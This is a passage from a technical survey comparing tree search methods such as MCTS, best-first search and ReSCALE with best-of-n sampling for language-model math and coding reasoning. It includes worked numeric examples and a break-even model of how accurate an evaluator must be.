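| *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* | Phi-3.5-mini, among others | PRM | 16 and 64 | Candidates | No consistent winner without the penalty |
| *GPRM* | Qwen2.5-7B | 4B PRM | 8 | Candidates, with total tokens reported | Search, for more tokens |
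| *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* | Dream 7B | ORM for answers, PRM for search | 1 to 32 | Matched compute | Best-of-n |

Problem difficulty explains part of the disagreement. Snell, Wu and Hugging Face's team all found that search helps on problems the generator seldom solves, but helps little or does harm on those it usually solves. A benchmark average combines both kinds of problem, so which method does better overall depends on how hard the benchmark is for that generator. This may also be why Cinquin and colleagues found no significant gain from search with a 7B model specialized in mathematics, which solved more than 70% of its problems by voting alone.

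The strength of the scorer relative to the generator probably explains more. Snell and colleagues used a PRM of the same size as the generator, and search lost at large budgets. Wu and colleagues gave most of their generators a scorer four to five times as large, and search stayed ahead. With a 72B generator, no open PRM was larger than the generator, and best-of-n won. But REBASE also won when the scorer and generator were both 34B, though by a smaller margin, so relative size doesn't explain everything. REBASE spreads its budget more evenly than beam search when scores are close, which should make it less likely that all its candidates build on the same mistake.

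Training the PRM on the generator's own solutions does not guarantee success. Snell and colleagues did this and still saw search performance decline, while Hugging Face's PRM worked well even though it was trained on a different model's solutions. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) also found no single best strategy across eight open models and four datasets, in experiments that generated more than 30 billion tokens.

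Finally, counting only generations can leave out enough compute to change which method is more efficient. For example, beam search with 4 candidates matched best-of-16 with a quarter as many generations. If each candidate takes 3.25 times as much compute as a scored sample, as in the uncached search in the earlier ten-step example, the 4 candidates use as much compute as 13 scored samples, and most of the fourfold saving is gone. If the scorer is seven times as large as the generator, they use as much as 20 samples, which is more than best-of-16. The full saving remains only with a cache.

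## Monte Carlo tree search and best-first search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and best-first search keep the whole tree, so they can return to a branch that scored badly at first, whereas beam search cannot return to partial solutions it has dropped. Returning to a branch uses tokens, and many published gains for MCTS come from comparisons with baselines that used far fewer tokens.

### One iteration with numbers

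MCTS repeats four phases until the budget runs out:

1. **Select.** Starting from the root, the program follows the child with the highest selection score until it reaches a point where it can add a step.
2. **Expand.** The generator writes one or more new steps there.
3. **Roll out or score.** The generator finishes the solution and an evaluator scores the result, or a value model scores the partial solution directly.
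4. **Back up.** The program adds the score to the running average of every partial solution on the path and raises their visit counts by one.

The usual selection score is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees:

UCT(a) = Q(a) + c × √(ln N / n(a))

Q(a) is the average score of the rollouts that passed through child *a*, n(a) is the number of visits to it, and *N* is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favors branches that have scored well. The second term is a bonus for branches with few visits, and the constant *c* sets its size.

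Suppose a search on Beth's cookies has run nine iterations with *c* = 0.5:

| First step | Visits | Average score | Bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 cookies | 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 3 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 2 = 8 cookies | 1 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The program selects "8 dozen", although "48 cookies" has a higher average. The generator adds a new step there, "8 × 12 = 96 cookies", and the rollout ends with "96 ÷ 16 = 6". If the evaluator scores that answer 0.90, the average for "8 dozen" rises to (3 × 0.50 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.60. Its UCT score is now 0.98, so the next iteration selects it again.

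The score of "8 cookies" also rises, from 0.84 to 0.86, because its parent has one more visit. MCTS therefore never abandons a branch for good, and it keeps using some of its compute on bad ones.

### What an iteration costs

A rollout near the top of the tree generates almost as many tokens as a fresh sample. If a solution has ten steps of 50 tokens each, a fresh sample takes 500 tokens. Adding a second step to an existing first step and rolling out the other eight takes 450. If the search writes four candidates for the second step and rolls out one, it generates 600. Rollouts get shorter as the tree gets deeper, but each expansion also generates candidates that may never lead to an answer. A tree search with *n* rollouts should therefore be compared with at least *n* independent samples, unless most of its rollouts start deep in the tree.

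One rollout gives a noisy estimate of value, and averaging many takes a lot of tokens. Sixteen rollouts from a second step would take 6,400 tokens, about the same as 13 fresh solutions. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an MCTS run on a math problem that estimated all its values from rollouts. A single tree used up to 20 million tokens, which cost about $100, and could take half an hour. The search also backtracked excessively, even from partial solutions with an estimated value of 1.0, probably because of the exploration bonus.

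A trained value model replaces the rollout by scoring the partial solution in one pass. In the ten-step example, an iteration with four candidates then generates 200 tokens instead of 600, plus the tokens the value model processes. But a rollout always produces an answer that can be counted in a final vote, while a search with a value model may use up a small token budget before it completes a solution. Training the value model also takes a lot of compute. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 completions per training problem from each of three checkpoints of their generator, or about 2.25 million completions for the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K.

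The generator can be used to score steps without any training. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, combined several such signals, depending on the task. Using the probability that the model assigned to a step takes almost no extra compute, since the model calculates it anyway. Asking the model whether the step is correct, and using the probability of "Yes" as the score, takes another prompt. Sampling several answers to a sub-question and measuring how many agree takes the most compute.

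Cheap judgment can make search worse than no search. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as a generator and swapped the evaluator in a breadth-first search that returns one answer:

| Evaluator | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No search, greedy decoding | 41.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 37.4% | 9.2% |
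| GPT-3.5, prompted | 45.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained as a value model | 52.5% | 64.8% |

The trained 7B model beat GPT-3.5 on both tasks, although GPT-3.5 is much stronger overall. The 7B model had learned from this generator's solutions to the same kind of problem.

### How best-first search stalls

Best-first search ranks its unextended partial solutions in one list and extends the top one, so it needs no visit counts or exploration bonus. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* switched to it as a more efficient alternative to the $100 trees.

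The greedy version ranks partial solutions only by score, so it can abandon a good one when scores fall with depth. Suppose the evaluator multiplies the probabilities that the steps are correct and gives every step of a good ten-step solution 0.95. After seven steps, the solution scores 0.70. Any first step with a score of 0.72 now ranks above it, even if that step is wrong, so the search returns to the top of the tree with three steps of the good solution left to write.

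Evaluator errors have a similar effect. The partial solutions that the evaluator overrates most rise to the top of the list. If 20 wrong first steps each score 0.8 and their continuations score 0.5, the search extends all 20 before it takes any of them to a third step. It extends a correct first step with an accurate score of 0.7 only after it has extended those 20.

If best-first search may extend the same partial solution more than once, an overrated one can stay ranked first indefinitely because its score never changes. In MCTS, poor results further down lower the average score of the whole branch. This does not guarantee that MCTS will beat simple sampling. Cinquin and colleagues tried both kinds of search and found no significant gain over best-of-n, and Wu and colleagues found MCTS worse than independent sampling at every budget.

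### RAP and the first claims for MCTS

Reasoning via planning (RAP), a method from Hao and colleagues, uses the same language model to propose actions and predict the situation each would produce, and searches over the results with MCTS. They tested it mainly with LLaMA-33B, an open model from early 2023.

Their largest gains came from Blocksworld, in which a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks. The figures are success rates by the minimum number of moves a puzzle needs:

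| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Coverage of 10 chains | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| One chain with GPT-4 | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

RAP returns one plan, so comparing it with the coverage of ten chains favors sampling in that respect. The comparison favors RAP in other respects, because the program gave it only legal moves and part of its score counted how many goal conditions a position already met, while the chains had neither kind of help. The puzzles are also small. A six-move puzzle has at most 5⁶, or 15,625, move sequences, which an ordinary program could enumerate.

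On GSM8K, ten iterations of RAP with a vote over the resulting answers solved 51.6% of problems, against 46.8% for a majority vote over ten chains. Hao and colleagues compared equal numbers of iterations and chains, but an iteration takes much more compute. At each step of a rollout, the model writes several candidate sub-questions and continues from the one with the best score. A single iteration solved 40.0%, against 29.4% for a single chain, which suggests that much of the gain came from the extra work inside each iteration. Ten iterations may have used as much compute as several dozen chains.

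PrOntoQA tests whether a model can apply stated rules to stated facts. RAP answered 94.2% of questions correctly with 20 iterations, compared with 89.8% for voting over 20 samples. The two methods could still have used very different numbers of tokens.

Later work often used an even weaker baseline, greedy decoding, which generates only one answer. In their survey, Wei and colleagues report that MCTS methods routinely gain 10–40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, but the typical settings they list for mathematics use 16 to 128 rollouts.

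### The first comparison at equal tokens

Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that counting finished answers does not show how much computation the tree search uses. Their system, TS-LLM, uses ideas from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself. A value model scores each new partial solution, and the program passes that score back up the tree without a rollout.

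They tested two versions of this search. MCTS-α runs several iterations from the current position, commits to a step chosen mostly by visit count, and never goes back. MCTS-Rollout starts every iteration from the problem itself and stops when it has enough answers. Despite its name, it also uses the value model for unfinished solutions.

The comparison gave independent sampling roughly as many generated tokens as the searches used. The table shows success rates, with tokens per problem in brackets. The weighted vote uses scores from a trained outcome reward model.

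| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Greedy value search | MCTS-α | MCTS-Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.8% (500) | 52.3% (500) | 52.5% (485) | 51.9% (561) | 47.8% (3,400) |
| Game of 24 | 14.6% (684) | 50.6% (684) | 64.8% (369) | 63.3% (412) | 71.3% (670) |
| PrOntoQA | 61.1% (273) | 83.2% (273) | 94.4% (126) | 99.4% (190) | 96.9% (210) |

On GSM8K, search had no real advantage over a weighted vote. Greedy value search beat the vote by 0.2 points, or about three of the 1,300 test questions, and both forms of MCTS did worse than the vote. Feng and colleagues wrote that they were surprised by how well such simple methods did.

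Their other results make the GSM8K comparison less favorable to MCTS. In a separate test, a weighted vote over ten samples reached 55.9%. Ten samples take about 1,000 tokens, less than a third of what MCTS-Rollout used to reach 47.8%.

Search did clearly better on the other two tasks. On the Game of 24, MCTS-Rollout beat the weighted vote by about 21 points at the same token count, and on PrOntoQA every search method beat the vote with fewer tokens. On chess endgames, MCTS-Rollout won 98.8% of games using 615 tokens, while the best of several independent attempts won 73.8% using 782. Positions in these tasks are compact and the options are limited, so a value model can learn to evaluate them. GSM8K solutions are harder to evaluate because they are free text, and the same wrong count can look plausible in many different wordings.

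MCTS-Rollout's lead on the Game of 24 depended on how many continuations the tree allowed for each partial solution. With at most six, it solved 43.8% of puzzles, while ten independent samples solved 52.9%. With a limit of 50, it solved 80.7%. A narrow tree fixes its options the first time it expands a partial solution, so further iterations cannot add a step that the generator missed.

These token counts leave out scoring. The value model was as large as the generator and scored every candidate step, so counting total compute would probably turn the tie on GSM8K into a loss for search.

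### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

Ugadiarov and colleagues repeated Feng and colleagues' setup with larger budgets and found that AlphaZero-style search eventually got worse. Their alternative, ReSCALE, changes how the search divides its iterations without changing the generator or value model. Each score in the table is an average over several settings of tree width, depth and number of iterations.

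| Method | GSM8K tokens | GSM8K accuracy | Game of 24 tokens | Game of 24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% |
| ReSCALE, small | 500–2,000 | 55.1% | 200–2,000 | 71.6% |
| AlphaZero-style, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| ReSCALE, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 83.4% |
| AlphaZero-style, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
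| ReSCALE, large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |
| Best-of-32 | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |

AlphaZero-style search multiplies each step's exploration bonus by the generator's probability for that step, and adds random noise to these probabilities at the root. It tends to choose the step with the most visits. In failed searches, Ugadiarov and colleagues found that a few steps had received most of the visits, and that larger budgets made the imbalance worse. A better step with few visits was therefore unlikely to be chosen.

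ReSCALE replaces the noise with Gumbel sampling. For each candidate, it draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds the logarithm of the candidate's probability. It then keeps the candidates with the highest totals. This selects several candidates at random according to their probabilities, without selecting any twice.

It then divides the iterations by sequential halving. With 24 iterations and eight candidates, each candidate gets one iteration in the first round. The program drops the worse half and gives two iterations to each of the remaining four candidates, then drops half again and gives four iterations to each of the last two. Visit counts no longer decide the winner, because every surviving candidate gets the same number of visits.

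ReSCALE ranks candidates between rounds by multiplying the estimated value by the sum of 50 and the highest visit count, then adding the result to the Gumbel total. After the first round, a lead of 0.1 in value adds 5.1 points, which is more than the log-probability gap of 3.9 between a step with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.01. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the value model once the first scores are in.

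In a test on GSM8K with 50 iterations, the full method reached 60.1% accuracy. Removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7%, more than removing the Gumbel noise, which lowered it by 1.7%.

From the medium to the large budget, ReSCALE gained only 0.5 points on GSM8K while using more than twice the tokens, and the standard deviation across settings was about one point. The evidence that ReSCALE keeps improving with a larger budget is therefore weaker than the evidence that the older search declines.

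The paper compares search with only one sampling baseline, best-of-32, at one budget per task, and it tests no voting method. Each sample takes about 110 tokens, so the large GSM8K budget would allow around 150 samples. Using the same base model, Feng and colleagues measured 55.9% for a weighted vote over ten samples, which is level with both searches at their small budget. The gap of 20 to 30 points on the Game of 24 is much harder to attribute to the limited baseline, although a program could check the answers and the paper does not report coverage. Both tests also use Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

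### Paraphrases that look like new ideas

MCTS also counts visits separately for steps that differ only in wording, such as "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" and "Beth bakes eight dozen cookies", so a reworded version of a familiar step gets the full bonus for novelty. In the cookie search after ten iterations, a paraphrase of "48 cookies" with one visit would get a bonus of 0.76. If the two shared a count of six visits, the bonus would be 0.31.

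*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this waste in a simplified model. If every inferior strategy has *m* equivalent wordings, a search that counts each wording separately eventually loses *m* times as much reward as one that counts them together.

Their remedy is to estimate how familiar a step is from the generator's internal representation of it. Each time the search reaches a step, a small added network is trained to predict a new list of random +1s and −1s from that representation. After *n* encounters with similar steps, the best prediction is the average of the *n* lists, which has a mean square of about 1/*n*. The inverse of the prediction's mean square therefore approximates the number of encounters, with paraphrases counted together.

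Using these counts instead of ordinary ones during inference raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 for Qwen3-4B. Both methods compared are MCTS, so the gains measure how much accuracy the standard method loses by using ordinary counts. The comparison does not test whether the modified search beats sampling.

### A direct test against repeated sampling

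*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* provides that comparison for standard MCTS. Every method had the same budget of generated tokens and returned the finished answer that the same 7B reward model scored highest, so repeated sampling is best-of-n here. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three runs:

| Benchmark | Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
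|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level | Repeated sampling | 39.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| MATH-500, hardest level | Standard MCTS | 33.3% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| MATH-500, hardest level | Budget-guided MCTS | 39.3% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Repeated sampling | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Standard MCTS | 3.9% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Budget-guided MCTS | 7.2% | 8.3% | 10.6% |

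On MATH-500, standard MCTS scored below repeated sampling at all three budgets, though the gap shrank from six points to two as the budget grew. In the experiments of Snell and colleagues, by contrast, beam search lost ground at larger budgets. On the harder AIME problems, MCTS was ahead at the two larger budgets, but the biggest gap was two of the 60 problems. Adaptive branching MCTS, which can add branches anywhere in the tree as it runs, also scored below repeated sampling on MATH-500 at every budget.

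Standard MCTS opens new branches so late that no tokens remain to finish them, according to the paper. The paper's budget-guided version multiplies the exploration bonus by the share of the budget that is left and adds a depth bonus that grows as the budget shrinks. With a quarter of the tokens left, an unfinished solution halfway to the usual answer depth gains a depth bonus of 0.375, and one at full depth gains 0.75. The depth bonus counteracts the pull toward shallow partial solutions, which also affects best-first search.

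Even so, the improved search averaged only 0.7 points more than repeated sampling on MATH-500. Excluding the reward model's compute from the budget favors the tree search. The table doesn't include majority or weighted voting, which might have been a stronger baseline than best-of-n.

### Equal runs, unequal tokens

In *Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization*, Yu, Bastian and colleagues (2025) matched the number of runs instead. Their system turns a written description of an optimization problem into a program that solves it. MCTS searches over plans for writing the program. In each iteration, the system writes a complete program, runs it and has a language model grade the result.

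Three iterations of the search were compared with three independent programs on 100 linear programming problems. A problem counted as solved if any of the three matched the reference solution.

| Method | Average success of one run | At least one success in three | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent programs | 75.0% | 78.0% | 13,788 |
| Full tree search | 66.3% | 82.0% | 64,584 |
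| Search on a few problems, plan reused on the rest | 74.0% | 78.0% | 19,595 |

Yu and colleagues state that they equalized the number of candidates but not total compute. The full search used 4.7 times as many tokens as sampling three programs, partly because the model rewrites the whole program after each step of the plan. The same number of tokens would generate about 14 independent programs. Going from one program to three raised coverage by three points. If each further tripling added another three points, 14 programs would solve about 82%, level with the search. Two data points cannot establish such a trend, but they are enough to doubt that the search's four-point lead would hold at equal compute.

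The search also had access to information that a user would lack. The grader receives the reference solution when there is one, and its grade guides later iterations, whereas independent programs get no such feedback.

The gap was much larger on a harder set of 50 wireless network problems. The full search found the optimum on 66% of them, while single programs from GPT-4 never did. The search used about 172,000 tokens per problem, enough to generate more than 300 single programs, but Yu and colleagues did not test how many problems 300 attempts would solve.

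## How accurate the evaluator must be

On the Game of 24, tree of thoughts got none of its top answers right when the evaluator chose at random, and 74% right when GPT-4 judged the steps. Search starts to beat sampling at an evaluator accuracy somewhere between these two. A simple model can be used to estimate roughly what that accuracy is and what it depends on.

### A break-even model

As in the earlier toy example, a solution has ten steps, but the generator now writes each step correctly with probability 0.8. The model makes three assumptions:

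- Steps are independent, so the 0.8 applies to every candidate at every step, provided that the earlier steps are right.
- Errors are unrecoverable, so one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.
- The evaluator is equally accurate at every step.

A single solution is then right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, and at least one of 16 is right with probability 1 − (1 − 0.107)¹⁶, or 0.84. If the evaluator picks a right solution 90% of the time when there is one, best-of-16 scores 0.84 × 0.9, or about 0.75.

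A greedy search that samples 16 candidates for each step and keeps only the highest-scoring one generates 160 steps, the same as best-of-16. If *q* is the chance that it keeps a correct step, it succeeds with probability *q*¹⁰, which equals 0.75 when *q* is about 0.97. The chance that all 16 candidates for a step are wrong is less than one in 100 billion, so *q* depends almost entirely on the evaluator.

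Picking a candidate at random gives *q* = 0.8, so to match best-of-16, the evaluator has to cut the error rate per step from 20% to less than 3%. With *q* = 0.95, the search succeeds only 60% of the time, 15 points below best-of-16.

If the generator gets each step right with probability 0.6 instead, a complete solution is right only 0.6% of the time. Best-of-16 then scores about 0.08, and search matches that at *q* ≈ 0.78. The evaluator now needs to remove less than half of the errors. The last column of the table gives the *q* at which search solves half of all problems.

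| Steps | Chance a step is right | Best-of-16 | Break-even *q* | *q* to solve half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

### Why hard and long problems favor search

When right solutions are rare, the coverage of *n* samples is roughly *n* times the chance that one sample is right. For *L* steps that are each right with probability *p*, the break-even point is then

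q ≈ p × (0.9n)^(1/L)

The second factor shrinks toward 1 as *L* grows, so on a very long problem search beats simple sampling with almost any evaluator that does better than chance. But both methods may still solve very few problems. With 40 steps at *p* = 0.8, search matches sampling at *q* = 0.86, where both solve about one problem in 500.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk puzzle with more than a million steps without making an error. If a model got each step right 99.9% of the time, sampling whole solutions would practically never succeed. The system instead sampled several answers for each step and took a vote. Voting replaced the evaluator, which is possible when each step has a short answer that the model usually gets right.

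A larger budget raises the break-even point. With 256 samples instead of 16, it rises from 0.97 to 0.99 at *p* = 0.8 and from 0.78 to 0.97 at *p* = 0.6. Extra samples keep adding coverage, but search already had a correct candidate at nearly every step. This is consistent with Snell and colleagues' results, in which beam search led at small budgets and fell behind at large ones. Scoring that takes more compute also raises the break-even point. In the earlier ten-step example, search with an uncached scorer used 3.25 times as much compute as best-of-16. With that much compute, best-of-n can draw 52 samples, and search breaks even at 0.99 for *p* = 0.8 and 0.87 for *p* = 0.6.

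The assumption most likely to fail on hard, long problems is that the evaluator's accuracy stays constant. A step that the generator gets wrong 40% of the time is probably also hard to judge, especially for an evaluator of similar size. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's judgments were noisier on harder problems. Harder steps also produce more wrong candidates, so *q* falls even if the evaluator judges each candidate equally well. The model therefore shows how much search could help on such problems, but the evaluator may not be accurate enough to achieve that gain.

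The other assumptions can fail too. Models sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which helps sampling because fewer complete solutions end up wrong. A correct step also doesn't always bring the model closer to an answer. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* that a model may restate the problem or list its constraints without finding a strategy.

### Simulated evaluators of known accuracy

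Chen, White and colleagues (2024) varied the evaluator's accuracy directly in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (This is a different group from the one that paired Llama-3 proposers and evaluators on the Game of 24.) Their generator, the 2023 open code model CodeLlama-13B, wrote SQL database queries for 400 questions from the Spider benchmark and 300 from the harder Bird, and Python programs for 500 problems from GSM8K.

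The baseline, called re-ranking, is best-of-5. The tree search is a best-first search in which each step is a clause of SQL or a line of Python. It gives each new step the best score among that step's rollouts and returns the first finished program that enters its list of candidates.

The simulated evaluator started from a true score *s* between 0 and 1, computed by comparing each program's output with the reference answer. It returned *s* with probability τ and the inverted score 1 − *s* otherwise. At τ = 1 it was perfect, and at τ = 0.8 it inverted one score in five.

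At τ = 0.8 and below, tree search consistently did worse than best-of-5. At τ = 0.9, its accuracy rose sharply and it began to do better than best-of-5. Taking the best score among several completions may explain part of the jump. If a hopeless step has five completions, the chance that the evaluator wrongly approves at least one is 67% at τ = 0.8 and 41% at τ = 0.9.

Even a perfect evaluator did not always guide the search. On Bird, a method that repeatedly revised a complete program solved 25 questions that tree search failed. In 12 of the 25, tree search chose the wrong partial program from several with the same score. Early in a search, every completion may fail, so every step scores zero and the evaluator cannot rank them.

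### Results with real evaluators

Chen and colleagues then used language models as evaluators. They measured accuracy on pairs, which is how often the evaluator scores a correct program above a wrong one for the same problem. Some evaluators also saw what a program returned when it ran, and any program that crashed scored zero. All the language-model evaluators in this table had that help:

| Dataset | Evaluator | Accuracy on pairs | Best-of-5 | Tree search |
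|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Spider | GPT-3.5 | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Spider | Simulated, perfect | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | CodeLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 85.1% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Bird | GPT-3.5 | 89.2% | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Bird | Simulated, perfect | 100% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 76.5% | 47.6% | 51.0% |
| GSM8K | Simulated, perfect | 100% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

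Tree search produced a statistically significant gain only with the perfect evaluator on Spider. Its GSM8K results cover only 100 of the 500 problems because the search was slow. The scores of 51.0% and 47.6% therefore come from different sets of problems, and the difference on the 100 shared problems was not statistically significant.

On Spider, best-of-5 scored within a point as well with the fine-tuned evaluator as with a perfect one. Better selection could add little, so search could beat best-of-5 only by finding correct programs that the five samples missed. Search did this with the perfect evaluator, but with the fine-tuned one it lost more correct programs than it gained.

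Chen and colleagues looked at the questions that best-of-5 got right and tree search got wrong, using the strongest evaluator for each task:

| Dataset | Evaluator preferred a wrong program | Search stopped before finding a right one |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 17 | 11 |
| Bird | 12 | 12 |
| GSM8K | 6 | 3 |

Over half of the failures came from the evaluator. When it overrated a wrong partial program, the search barely explored the alternatives. The failure counts leave out the questions on which tree search did better. There were about 17 of those on Spider, since tree search did worse on 28 questions but its total score was only 11 questions lower.

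Tree search had a larger budget than best-of-5. On Bird, it took 263 to 405 seconds per question, against 16 to 24 for best-of-5, or about 15 to 23 times as long with the same evaluator. This advantage makes its failure to gain with real evaluators stronger evidence against it. It also suggests that the accuracy threshold at equal compute is above 0.9. With a perfect evaluator, dozens of extra samples could have raised the baseline but not lowered it, and they might have closed the five-point gap on Spider. Extra samples would help less with an imperfect evaluator, because they also add wrong programs that it might overrate.

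Much of the time went into completing partial programs. Scoring them unfinished would have been faster, but the models did this poorly in preliminary tests. The evaluators were also models from 2023. GPT-4 Turbo ranked 93.8% of GSM8K pairs correctly without seeing the output, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the search runs because of its cost.

More recent results show that frequent checking can also hurt coding agents, which fix software over many steps. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), agents resolved 72.28% of tasks when a trained verifier checked 0.47% of steps and 67.16% when it checked every step. A possible reason, under the break-even model, is that selecting among candidates improves a step only if *q* is higher than *p*, the chance that the generator's first attempt is right. If the generator gets 99% of steps right, an evaluator with *q* = 0.97 lowers accuracy.

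### Why accuracy on pairs is not *q*

Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.9 is not directly comparable to the model's break-even of 0.97. The threshold is for accuracy on pairs, where the evaluator chooses between one right and one wrong candidate, whereas the break-even is for *q*, which also depends on how many candidates there are and how many are right.

Suppose an evaluator labels each candidate right or wrong, is correct 90% of the time, and picks at random among the candidates it labels right. This is how the simulated evaluator works on GSM8K at τ = 0.9, if ties are broken at random. Its chance of picking a right candidate varies widely:

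| Candidates | Picks a right one |
|---|---|
| One right, one wrong | 90% |
| One right, four wrong | 75% |
| One right, 15 wrong | 46% |
| 16 steps, each right with probability 0.8 | 97% |
| 16 ten-step solutions, each right with probability 0.107 | 50% |

Of 16 candidate steps, about 13 are right and three are wrong. The evaluator approves 11 or 12 of the right ones and usually none of the wrong ones, so *q* is 0.97, the break-even value for the first problem. At *p* = 0.6, an evaluator that labels 70% of steps correctly is enough to break even. The match with Chen and colleagues' 0.9 is partly a coincidence, because their programs differ in length and their budgets were unequal.

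The last row shows that the model's assumptions favored sampling. The model assumed that the evaluator picks a right answer 90% of the time when the samples include one, which is harder than labeling 90% of answers correctly. If the evaluator labels both steps and finished answers with 90% accuracy, search scores 76% and best-of-16 scores 50%. The break-even point therefore depends on both the evaluator's overall quality and how much harder steps are to judge than finished answers.

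Accuracy on pairs also hides which kind of mistake an evaluator makes. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, distinguish accepting a wrong step from rejecting a right one. A search that accepts a wrong step builds on it, while a search that rejects a right step can simply ask for another. Compare two evaluators on the ten-step problem with *p* = 0.8:

| Evaluator | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Accuracy on pairs | *q* | Search succeeds |
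|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 74% | 0.99 | 91% |
| Lenient | 98% | 50% | 74% | 0.89 | 30% |

The strict and lenient evaluators rank pairs equally well, but search does far better than best-of-16 with the strict one and far worse with the lenient one. The strict evaluator can reject half of the right steps without much harm because 16 candidates nearly always include a right step that it accepts.

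These calculations assume that the evaluator's errors are independent. In practice, if it misreads the cookie problem and gives "48 cookies" a high score, it will probably do the same for every candidate with that answer, and sampling more candidates will not average out the error. This may be why GPT-3.5, with 90.0% accuracy on Spider, did not produce the gain that the simulated evaluator did at 0.9.

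Even independent errors become a problem as the number of candidates grows, because the highest score is more likely to belong to a candidate whose score was inflated by noise. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* derives a maximum useful beam width that grows exponentially with (Δ/σ)², where Δ is the quality advantage of correct paths over incorrect ones and σ is the noise level in the scores. Halving the noise therefore quadruples the exponent. When the noise is large enough, the best width is one, and search gives no benefit.

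Chen and colleagues measured the evaluator's accuracy on complete programs, which their tree search also scored. The *q* in the model, however, applies to choices between unfinished solutions. An evaluator that ranks 90% of finished programs correctly may do much worse when it sees only the first three lines of each.

### How many generator calls step checking saves

The clearest case for checking steps is theoretical and rests mostly on assuming a perfect checker. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a generator that writes a string of *D* tokens that must satisfy a constraint. A process verifier reads the start of a string and accepts it if at least one continuation would satisfy the constraint. The paper measures efficiency by the expected number of calls to the generator, with one call per token.

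Their simplest example has a generator that writes *D* tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the string of all zeros is correct. Writing whole strings until one is correct takes *D* × 2^*D* calls on average, while redrawing each token until the process verifier accepts it takes 2*D*. The saving is exponential, as in the example by Azarmehr and colleagues in which each step had an even chance of being right.

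The same argument applies when each of a solution's *L* steps is right with probability *p*. Sampling whole solutions until one is right takes *L*/*p*^*L* generated steps on average, while checking each step and resampling it until it is right takes *L*/*p*. For ten steps, the averages are 93 and 12.5 at *p* = 0.8, and about 1,650 and 17 at *p* = 0.6.

Botta and colleagues also prove that some tasks are hard for any algorithm without a process verifier. In one, the goal is to produce a string with an even number of 1s. The generator picks every bit but the last at random, then sets the last bit to make the number of 1s odd, except after one secret sequence. Finding that sequence takes at least 2^(*D*−1) calls on average.

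However, a process verifier as they define it would not help with this task. Any unfinished string can be continued to an even total, so the verifier accepts them all. An evaluator that estimates value would help, because it would reveal the secret sequence one bit at a time.

A second hardness result uses the knapsack problem, which here means choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A process verifier would have to decide whether a partial choice can still reach the total, which is itself a knapsack problem. The generator is called fewer times, but the verifier takes on the extra work, which is not counted in the theory. Step checking saves compute overall only if judging a partial solution takes much less compute than completing it.

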